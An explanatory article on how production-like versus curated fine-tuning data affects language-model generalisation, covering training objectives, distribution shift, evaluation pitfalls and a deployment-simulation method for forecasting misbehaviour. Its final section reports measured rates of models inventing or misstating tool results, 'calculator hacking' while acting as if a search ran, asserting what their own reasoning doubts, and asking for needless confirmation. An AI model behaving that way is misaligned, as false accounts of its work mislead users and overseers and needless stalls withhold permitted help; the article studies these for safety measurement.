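# How the choice of fine-tuning data affects generalisation: production-like data and curated data compared

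## What counts as production-like data, and what it means to generalise

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into products such as chat assistants and coding agents. Production-like fine-tuning data resembles what the finished model will encounter in use, and includes logged conversations, users' ratings and the software environments of deployed agents. Curated data is data that somebody selected, wrote or synthesised to a specification, such as answers by paid experts or maths problems written by another model.

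A model trained on either production-like or curated data will usually do well on inputs like those in its training set. Generalisation is how well it does on other kinds of input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on natural language processing and found little agreement about what good generalisation looks like or how to test for it. For decades, researchers had randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, so the two closely resembled each other. Models reached human-level scores on such tests, then failed on text from another genre, another group of speakers, or a slightly different wording of the same task.

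To say which data generalises better, one has to specify what in a dataset resembles production and which unfamiliar inputs count as a test of generalisation.

### How fine-tuning uses data

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplies the right name, then continues with state governors, gambling law and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names George W. Bush, adds the dates of his presidency and stops.

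The simplest form of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, D for the dataset, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the response after that prompt. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

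Fine-tuning trains the model to make each given response more probable after its prompt, on average over the dataset. Lambert points out that this is the pretraining loss, except that in practice the training code masks the prompt, so the model isn't trained to predict what users write. The model therefore learns to produce the responses in the contexts that the prompts provide.

Choosing the better of two responses is often easier than writing a good one, and most recipes go on to use such choices. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt, x. A reward model r then learns to score the preferred response, y_w, above the rejected one, y_l, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. If one response scores one point higher than the other, the predicted chance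 that the judge prefers it is 73%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates its own responses to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the model close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, since the reward model does not reliably generalise beyond them.

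Their method, DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs. It takes the score of a response from the model in training itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the score is positive when training has made the response more probable than it was. DPO then minimises the reward model's loss, with this score in place of r:

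$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss falls when the probability of the preferred response rises by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates. The basic version uses pairs fixed in advance, whereas RLHF keeps generating new responses as the model changes.

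Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3*, their report on a family of openly documented models. For example, the model attempts a maths problem and earns a fixed reward only if its answer is correct. Developers now combine all these methods. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models for different domains and then merge their skills into one model. A developer may therefore have to choose data many times for a single product.

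### Four parts of a dataset

SFT uses prompts and responses. Preference data adds feedback, a judgement of how good a response is. Both also involve a situation, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's first message), the available tools and the length of the task. The prompts, responses, feedback and situation can each resemble production or be designed, independently of the others.

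When people call fine-tuning data production-like or curated, they usually mean its prompts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of about a million conversations with production-like prompts, gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to the release of their chats. For curated prompts, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write maths problems, each based on one of about 250,000 personas. One persona was a machine learning researcher interested in neural networks.

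The replies in WildChat are production-like as well, since ChatGPT gave them to real users. Replies can also be written specifically for training. For example, where a source dataset contained answers from a weaker model, the Tülu 3 team kept the prompts and had GPT-4o write new answers.

Feedback, such as a thumbs-up, is production-like when it comes from people using the product. For Tülu 3's preference data, GPT-4o instead rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the lower-rated responses.

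The training situation gets the least attention. For a coding model, it is production-like if the model trains with the same tools and kind of code repository that its customers use. A designed situation may contain much less. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported that at the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats with a user, without tool calls. It later added tool definitions to them.

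One portion of the Tülu 3 data combines prompts from WildChat with new responses from a pool of models and judgements from GPT-4o. Only the prompts are real user data. If each of the four parts can independently be production-like or not, there are sixteen combinations, and fifteen of them are production-like in at least one respect. Two experiments that both report a result about real data may therefore have varied entirely different parts.

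### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and which outputs go with it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model trained on and the one it faces later. Hupkes and colleagues split the distribution into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and classify shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right output for any given input stays the same. Label shift is a change in the right outputs for the same inputs. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In a full shift, both factors change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 work on distributional shift, instead uses "label shift" only for a change in how often each output occurs.

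Under label shift, the same input calls for a different answer than it did before. Hupkes and colleagues describe addressing this by adding an indication of the domain to the input. For a language model, system prompts and tool lists can provide that indication. For example, "Clear out the old files" calls for instructions in an ordinary chat, but for some caution from an agent that can delete files. A model with the tool list in its input has the information to distinguish the two cases, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so after training on chat alone.

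In practice, a deployed model faces more specific kinds of shift. Topics change, as when a classifier trained on reviews of existing products is applied to reviews of a new one. Users change, and with them dialect, language and expertise. Time also passes. WildChat's conversations run from April 2023 to the start of May 2024, so a model fine-tuned on them has to handle software, events and prompting habits that the data predates. Formats change from full sentences to keywords, or from a single question to a long document with a question at the end. Tasks get harder, often by getting longer. A chat model may also be used for an agentic task, where it acts through tools over several steps and an early mistake affects later steps.

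These shifts can happen together. An agent released to a new group of customers may encounter new topics, formats and tools, and you cannot tell from a fall in its success rate alone which of them caused it.

Pretraining complicates this further, because a topic absent from the fine-tuning data may have been plentiful in the pretraining text, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Success on that topic is then weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers can at least inspect how the fine-tuning data relates to the test data, and can compare scores with and without fine-tuning. They found that few studies did so.

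### The case for production-like data

Lambert's rule of thumb is that the best prompts come from a distribution similar to the tasks of interest. Production logs fit this rule almost by definition, because they contain the requests people actually make, in their real proportions, including some that no designer would have thought of.

A designed set of questions can differ greatly from what users ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares the two for a university chatbot in Warsaw that looks up faculty documents before answering. Kucia and Gawlik used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the documents, and collected 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones.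 The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones, while thesis procedures were about five times as common in the generated set. Generating more questions would not have helped much, since a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the categories in the full set. The remaining questions mostly added coverage of more documents.

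The mismatch affected the choice of search method. On generated questions, a method that combined keywords with similarity of meaning found the right document among its top five results 90% of the time, against 85% for similarity alone. On the students' questions, the combined method scored 53% against 55%, a difference of three questions out of 165, and took 1.7 times as long. The study concerns evaluation at one faculty, and the students' questions come from a survey instead of logs. It shows that generated prompts can miss what people ask, but not how a model fine-tuned on those prompts would behave.

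Synthetic data can match real data on an average and still differ in distribution. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries from a production system with synthetic versions. One synthetic set had a mean length of 6.5 words, close to the real queries' 7.0, but only 0.2% of its queries were single words, compared with 8.8% of the real ones. Having a model play the user does not guarantee realistic data either. In a preliminary test on a writing task, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that a pretrained model behaved more like real users than its fine-tuned counterpart did. The test covered only one pair of small models, but it suggests that training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating users.

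### The case for curated data

One reason to curate data is that SFT raises the probability of whatever responses the dataset contains, good or bad, and logged responses are what an earlier model happened to produce. About 76% of WildChat's conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the GPT-4 family had already surpassed. Zhao and colleagues also found that at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns as toxic. The Tülu 3 team used only the GPT-4 portion of WildChat. It also filtered all its data to remove responses containing information about models or their developers, which could teach a new model to introduce itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports consistent improvements from rewriting the responses in its training data.

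A second argument for curated data is that production-like data contains few examples of rare requests, because it keeps the proportions of real use. A type of request that makes up one in ten thousand conversations will hardly appear in a sample of logs, even if the answer matters a great deal. Designers of a curated dataset can include more examples of it. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, 6.1% of requests were for mathematical reasoning. By the counts that Lambert and colleagues publish, maths makes up about 36% of the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data, and safety and refusals another 12%. The team chose this mixture, which no plausible population of users would produce, to build particular skills. They also found that real queries were important for general chat.

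Curated data also lets designers include examples that production logs contain only by chance. For instance, they can pair a harmful request with a similar harmless one, so that the model learns to tell them apart instead of refusing both.

A few thousand excellent examples might be enough for fine-tuning if it mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Lambert accepts this view for light fine-tuning but argues that it no longer holds for recent frontier models, whose developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

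The cases for production-like data and curated data are partly compatible. The argument for coverage is mainly about prompts and situations, while the argument for quality is about responses and feedback, so a developer can combine them by pairing real user questions with carefully written answers. They disagree about whether to train on the mix of requests that users send now or on a mix that gives more weight to requests that are rare, difficult or likely to become more common.

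### Why the test distribution needs a name

An invented example shows what is at stake in the proportions. Suppose that three kinds of request make up all the use of a product, and that two models succeed on them at these rates:

| Kind of request (invented) | Share of use | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Questions of fact | 30% | 70% | 75% |
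| Coding tasks | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Weighted by use, model A averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 73%. Model B averages 73.5%, which most developers would call a tie. If coding grows until the mix is 30% writing, 30% fact and 40% coding, model A's average drops to 61% and model B's to 69%, although neither model has become better or worse at any kind of request. With a mix of 70% writing, 25% fact and 5% coding, model A leads by 75.5% to 74.25%.

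This is a sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same but their shares change. A developer who knows the new shares can correct for the change by weighting each kind of request by its new share divided by its old one, here 0.5 for writing, 1 for fact and 4 for coding. Weighting can't correct for a kind of request that the old data lacks entirely, as the generated questions in Warsaw lacked the academic calendar, because there are no examples to weight. When the future shares are unknown, Hupkes and colleagues point to accuracy on the worst-served group as an alternative to the average. Model B scores higher on that measure, 60% to 40%, whatever the shares.

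The example simplifies by holding each success rate fixed. Next year's coding tasks may also be longer or involve unfamiliar tools, which would change the 40% and the 60% too. Even with fixed rates, which model generalises better depends on the distribution used to test them.

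## How generalisation under distribution shift is measured

Once researchers have specified the test distribution, they can measure generalisation in a fairly fixed order. They set aside a test set that differs from the training data in the way they care about, remove any overlap between the two, choose a metric, and repeat the training to see how much the score varies by chance. Then they compare the arms of the experiment (the models trained on each dataset or with each method). In-distribution data comes from the same source as the training set, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a source that differs from it in a stated way.

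### Building the held-out test

A held-out test set is data that developers keep out of training and out of every decision they make during development. How they split the data determines which shift the test measures. If they split the conversations in a chat log at random, the same users appear in both the training and test sets, along with their recurring projects and turns of phrase. To test on new users, developers have to put all of a person's conversations in the same set. To test on future conversations, they train on those up to a certain day and test on later ones.

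A split by date also guards against leakage, where a model has already seen the test items, perhaps in pretraining. *ThinkBench* (2025) tested models on existing problems and on altered versions of them. The alterations reduced most models' accuracy much less on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, than on an older set of AIME problems. The older problems had probably leaked into training data, which raised scores on their original wording.

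To split by domain, researchers might train a model on Reddit posts and test it on news articles. A split by format keeps the task the same but changes how it is presented. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that rephrasing the templates lowered accuracy on one sentence-completion task from 98% to 71%, and that changing the symbols for the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 65% to 60%.

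When researchers split training and test data by difficulty, they need to check that the out-of-distribution test is harder than the training data. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model stayed within 7% of the best possible result on one set of tasks outside its training range. Those tasks may have been easier than the training tasks because conditions changed less often.

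Good results on one OOD test don't guarantee good results on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used seven other datasets as OOD tests. After fine-tuning on the SNLI dataset, Meta's OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. They also checked whether a model that scored higher on one OOD test than its in-distribution score predicted tended to do the same on another. This was true for some pairs of tests and the reverse was true for others, and the pattern varied between models. The models saw at most 128 training examples of a single task, so results from larger fine-tuning runs may be more consistent.

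Training can improve a model on one kind of prompt while making it worse on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a model that behaves this way. They first taught a small Gemma model to answer half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and lowered it on B from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. An in-distribution test, which would use only A-labelled questions, would have shown only the improvement. In a variant with years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 did not fix the model's performance on tasks marked 2026 or 2027. The experiment shows that such failures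 are possible, but not how often they arise in ordinary training.

### Removing overlap with the training data

Test items can also get into the fine-tuning data by accident, and a model may then answer them from memory. Lambert and colleagues checked the Tülu 3 data for this by looking for shared 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. A token in a test item matches a training prompt if it belongs to an 8-gram that also appears in that prompt. The item and the prompt overlap if more than half of the item's tokens match. A dataset counts as contaminated if its prompts overlap with more than 2% of the items in any one evaluation.

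A test question of 40 tokens therefore needs at least 21 matched tokens. The rule can catch a maths problem that someone has copied with new numbers, but a paraphrase that changes every eighth token would escape it. The team also tried comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and can in principle detect paraphrases, but found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar.

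They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with an evaluation reserved for the end of the project. When a dataset was contaminated with an evaluation used during development, they dropped it if the model did about as well without it. Otherwise, they removed only the matching examples. This removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a maths dataset, and the 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations that overlapped with safety tests, so real conversations need decontamination too. Researchers comparing two training sets have to decontaminate both against every test, or the more contaminated set gains an unfair advantage.

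Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without copying any of it, by repeatedly choosing the data mixture that scores best on it. The Tülu 3 team therefore separated development evaluations from unseen ones, whose scores it did not examine while developing the models. For maths, it developed against MATH and GSM8K and held back DeepMind Mathematics. For instruction-following, it developed against IFEval, which tests constraints such as a required number of paragraphs, and generated training prompts that covered IFEval's 25 types of constraint. A high IFEval score is then weak evidence that the model can follow other kinds of constraint, so the unseen suite includes a new test of those, IFEval-OOD. The team had no unseen evaluation for safety.

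### The generalisation gap and effective robustness

The simplest metric is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, but a model may do well on it just by being better at everything. The generalisation gap is in-distribution performance minus OOD performance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which model A falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B's OOD score is one point higher, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

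The gap has a weakness of its own, since a model that is equally bad everywhere has a gap of zero. It also takes no account of how much accuracy models normally lose. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to deal with this. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that accuracy on the standard test closely predicted accuracy on several shifted tests. Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy beyond that prediction:

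$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here f is a model, acc_ID and acc_OOD are its accuracies on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, and β gives the out-of-distribution accuracy of ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy as f. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line.

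The gap and effective robustness can disagree when the accuracy that models normally lose under shift depends on their in-distribution accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 80% in-distribution accuracy reach 70% OOD, and those with 90% reach 84%. Model C scores 80% in-distribution and 71% OOD, and model D scores 90% and 83%. Model D has the smaller gap, 7 points against 9. But model C has the higher effective robustness, because its OOD accuracy is one point above that of ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy, while model D's is one point below. Model D is still the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on the OOD test, since it scores 83% against 71%.

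High effective robustness can accompany a loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause errors, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 classifiers on the same test by an average of 8.5 points. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved robustness to several natural shifts, and some models trained on far more data gained no robustness. Estimating β requires many models, so effective robustness is impractical to measure in an experiment with only two or three.

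### Model judges and their biases

Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, so a judge compares each of the model's responses with a reference answer or another model's response. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The judge is often another language model, which may be biased towards longer answers, answers in a style like its own, or answers shown in a particular position.

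The preference for length matters especially in comparisons between datasets. If the curated responses are longer than the logged ones, the model trained on them will probably write longer answers and may win for that reason alone. For the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, Lambert and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) checked their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against human annotators. The judge and the humans agreed on 98.4% of verdicts about harmful answers, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. Because there were only two possible verdicts, random verdicts would have agreed with the humans half the time. Pairs of judge models agreed on conciseness in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the judges and the model under evaluation. With judges like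 these, a difference of a few points in conciseness would be weak evidence that one training set produces more concise answers than another.

### Noise from prompts and from training runs

A win rate is an estimate from a sample of prompts. If the true rate is p and the test has n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 50% and 500 prompts, this is about 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a win rate within 4.4 points of the true rate, so a result of 53% is compatible with no advantage. A generalisation gap combines the sampling errors of two tests. With 500 prompts in each and win rates near 50%, its standard error is about 3.2 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

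Results also vary between training runs, and evaluating on more prompts does not reduce this variation. The random seed affects details such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds. Average scores on the evaluation suite ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 across five runs of the 8B model, but from 70.0 to 72.6 across three runs of the 70B model. With only one 70B run per dataset, a researcher could therefore mistake a 2.6-point difference caused by the seed for an effect of the data. Reporting the best of several runs for one dataset and a single run for the other would also bias the comparison.

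OOD scores can vary widely between runs even when in-distribution scores are stable. Boglioni and colleagues report scores of 94.3% ± 1.3 on SNLI and 68.8% ± 13.3 on SciTail, another dataset for the same task, over three runs of a smaller OPT model trained on SNLI.

### Comparing fine-tuning methods

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used these tools to compare SFT, RLHF and best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes sixteen responses and a reward model picks one. All three started from Meta's early LLaMA 7B model, and GPT-4 judged the responses against reference answers.

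For summarisation, the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested out of distribution (OOD) on news articles. Best-of-16 beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, on both kinds of text. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts, so no method clearly generalised better as measured by the gap between in-distribution and OOD performance.

For instruction-following, the in-distribution prompts came from the same automatic procedure as the training prompts. One out-of-distribution test, AlpacaEval, drew its prompts from several public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, put several steps into each prompt, with later steps often building on earlier ones. RLHF scored highest on all three tests. The drop from in-distribution performance was about the same for RLHF and SFT on AlpacaEval, but much smaller for RLHF on Sequential Instructions.

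RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution test, which suggests an advantage that the gap does not show. But the difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 2 points with roughly 1,000 prompts in the in-distribution test and 800 in AlpacaEval. The result on Sequential Instructions is better evidence that RLHF works under a large shift.

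RLHF also reduced the diversity of the outputs. Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen summaries for each of 500 inputs, and RLHF's summaries of a given text were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT's. Diversity fell less across summaries of different inputs. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model lowered both performance and diversity. Less varied output is a drawback in story writing and when developers want to sample many candidate responses and keep the best.

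The SFT and RLHF models in this experiment differed in data as well as method. For instruction-following, the SFT model was trained on answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, while RLHF added human judgements of which responses were better. Some of RLHF's advantage may come from that additional feedback.

In a re-evaluation first released in 2025, Janiak and colleagues reused the instruction-following tests but separately scored factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which meant offering constructive alternatives when refusing a harmful request. They also added the preference methods DPO, KTO (which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad) and ORPO (which combines SFT with a preference term). No method was best on everything. On AlpacaEval, the share of answers at least as factual as the reference fell from 77.6% to 58.9% for RLHF and from 74.0% to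 60.5% for SFT. By that measure, RLHF generalised worse than SFT, while DPO (66.2%) and KTO (66.9%) did better than both.

The differences in safety were much larger. The SFT model gave harmful answers to 19.5% of harmful prompts in the in-distribution test and 91.3% in DataAdvisor, an OOD test. DPO's rates were 1.5% and 2.4%, and RLHF's were 5.2% and 2.0%. But the SFT model had trained only on general instructions, while the others had also trained on safety preference data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. DPO's lead also depended on the base model. When Janiak and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2, DPO gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the DataAdvisor prompts and KTO to 15.8%.

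Kirk and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how similar each test was to the training prompts. Sequential Instructions differs from the training data in difficulty but covers the same subjects, so it scored as slightly more similar than the in-distribution test. A developer who relied on embeddings alone would have missed this shift, where the study found RLHF's clearest advantage.

### The crossed design

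When models are fine-tuned on data from different sources, each has an advantage on tests from its own source, because it has learned that source's topics, phrasing and format. The reference answers can add to this advantage if they come from the same source as the training responses. In Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, for example, text-davinci-003 wrote both the SFT training responses and the reference answers.

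A crossed design reveals the advantage. Researchers train one model on each dataset, then test both models on held-out data from each source and from at least one other source that neither was trained on. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a comparison, although its models are classifiers that identify which language model wrote a response. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain prompts from real users, while UltraChat and Cosmopedia are mainly synthetic. The table shows some of the accuracy results, in percent.

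| Training data | UltraChat test | WildChat test | LMSYS-Chat test | Cosmopedia test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (synthetic) | 96.3 | 92.4 | 89.9 | 98.9 |
| WildChat (real users) | 95.1 | 95.7 | 90.2 | 99.1 |

Testing only on UltraChat would favour the synthetic data by 1.2 points, while testing only on WildChat would favour the real data by 3.3. On the two further sources, the classifier trained on WildChat leads by 0.3 and 0.2 points, too little to separate the classifiers without repeated runs. Using both further sources helps because LMSYS-Chat resembles WildChat and Cosmopedia resembles UltraChat, so either alone might favour one of the classifiers. The generalisation gap would be misleading here, since both classifiers score higher on Cosmopedia than on their own source, presumably because Cosmopedia is easier.

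Effective robustness has the same problem. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the order reversed when YFCC was. A model does relatively badly on the other dataset's test, so β predicts a lower OOD score for it and its actual score looks impressive by comparison.

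Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting OOD accuracy from both in-distribution tests together. They tried this on models trained on ImageNet and models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. On one OOD test, the ImageNet models' effective robustness fell from 3.9 points to 0.6, so most of their apparent advantage had come from the choice of in-distribution test.

A crossed design comparing production-like and curated fine-tuning data needs three test sets: held-out real use, which deployment logs can supply, held-out curated prompts, and prompts from a third source. The two arms should also share a base model, a number of examples and a training procedure. If the production-like arm trains on logged prompts with their logged responses, and the curated arm on written prompts with expert responses, the design can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses. To isolate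 the effect of the prompts, the same model or group of people has to answer both sets.

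## Predicting behaviour in deployment by replaying real conversations

Logs of real use can serve as test data as well as training data. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays recent ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and checks its forecasts against real use. By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed Deployment Simulation among the company's regular methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

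Most safety tests use prompts that someone wrote, or picked because they are difficult. These tests show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

### How the simulation works

The team draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, Y, after removing information that identifies the users. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest, including Y's reply. The candidate model, X, then writes a new reply.

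An automated audit searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any it finds to its list. The team then finalises the instructions for a set of graders, one for each behaviour. The graders are copies of another model, GPT-5 Thinking, and the forecast for a behaviour is the share of replies that its grader flags. In the paper's notation, this share is r_c(X → Y), the rate of behaviour c when model X answers conversations from model Y's deployment. It is an estimate of r_c(X), the rate when X has users of its own. After release, the team runs the same graders on X's real conversations and compares the two rates.

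The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The study tracked twenty behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

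The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release. It revised them after the release, having improved the simulation but not yet looked at the real rates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. The study compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among harmful-content behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where none of the models failed on its prompts, so it predicted no change. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was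 right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27. For large changes across all twenty behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the result favours a representative sample of real prompts over a selection of difficult ones. It does not show how real prompts compare with invented ones.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

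| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have given OpenAI advance warning of a threefold rise in false accounts of tool use, but the last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have detected it before that release, but forecasting its rate in a later model proved much harder.

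Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so just knowing which ones are common would produce a high correlation. A tougher baseline assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline on 11 of 20 behaviours and had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but the baseline is by definition wrong by at least that much on those behaviours, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

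The same graders produce the forecast and the rate measured in deployment. If a grader misses half of all cases, it will probably do so in both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the rates in this replay and GPT-5.4's real rates then came from the environment, while any difference between this replay and GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations came from the conversations.

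The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this mismatch.

The method is still limited by its reliance on old conversations. When a conversation has several turns, the user's later messages respond to the older model's replies. The new model might have asked a question at the start and received different information. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. Preliminary attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. These problems had modest effects between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but those models are closely related.

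Users' requests also change with the seasons, world events and new features. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because of updates to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, but even those would not show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. In July 2026, OpenAI reported pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that evaluations should match real tasks in both length and type.

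### Whether the model recognises a test

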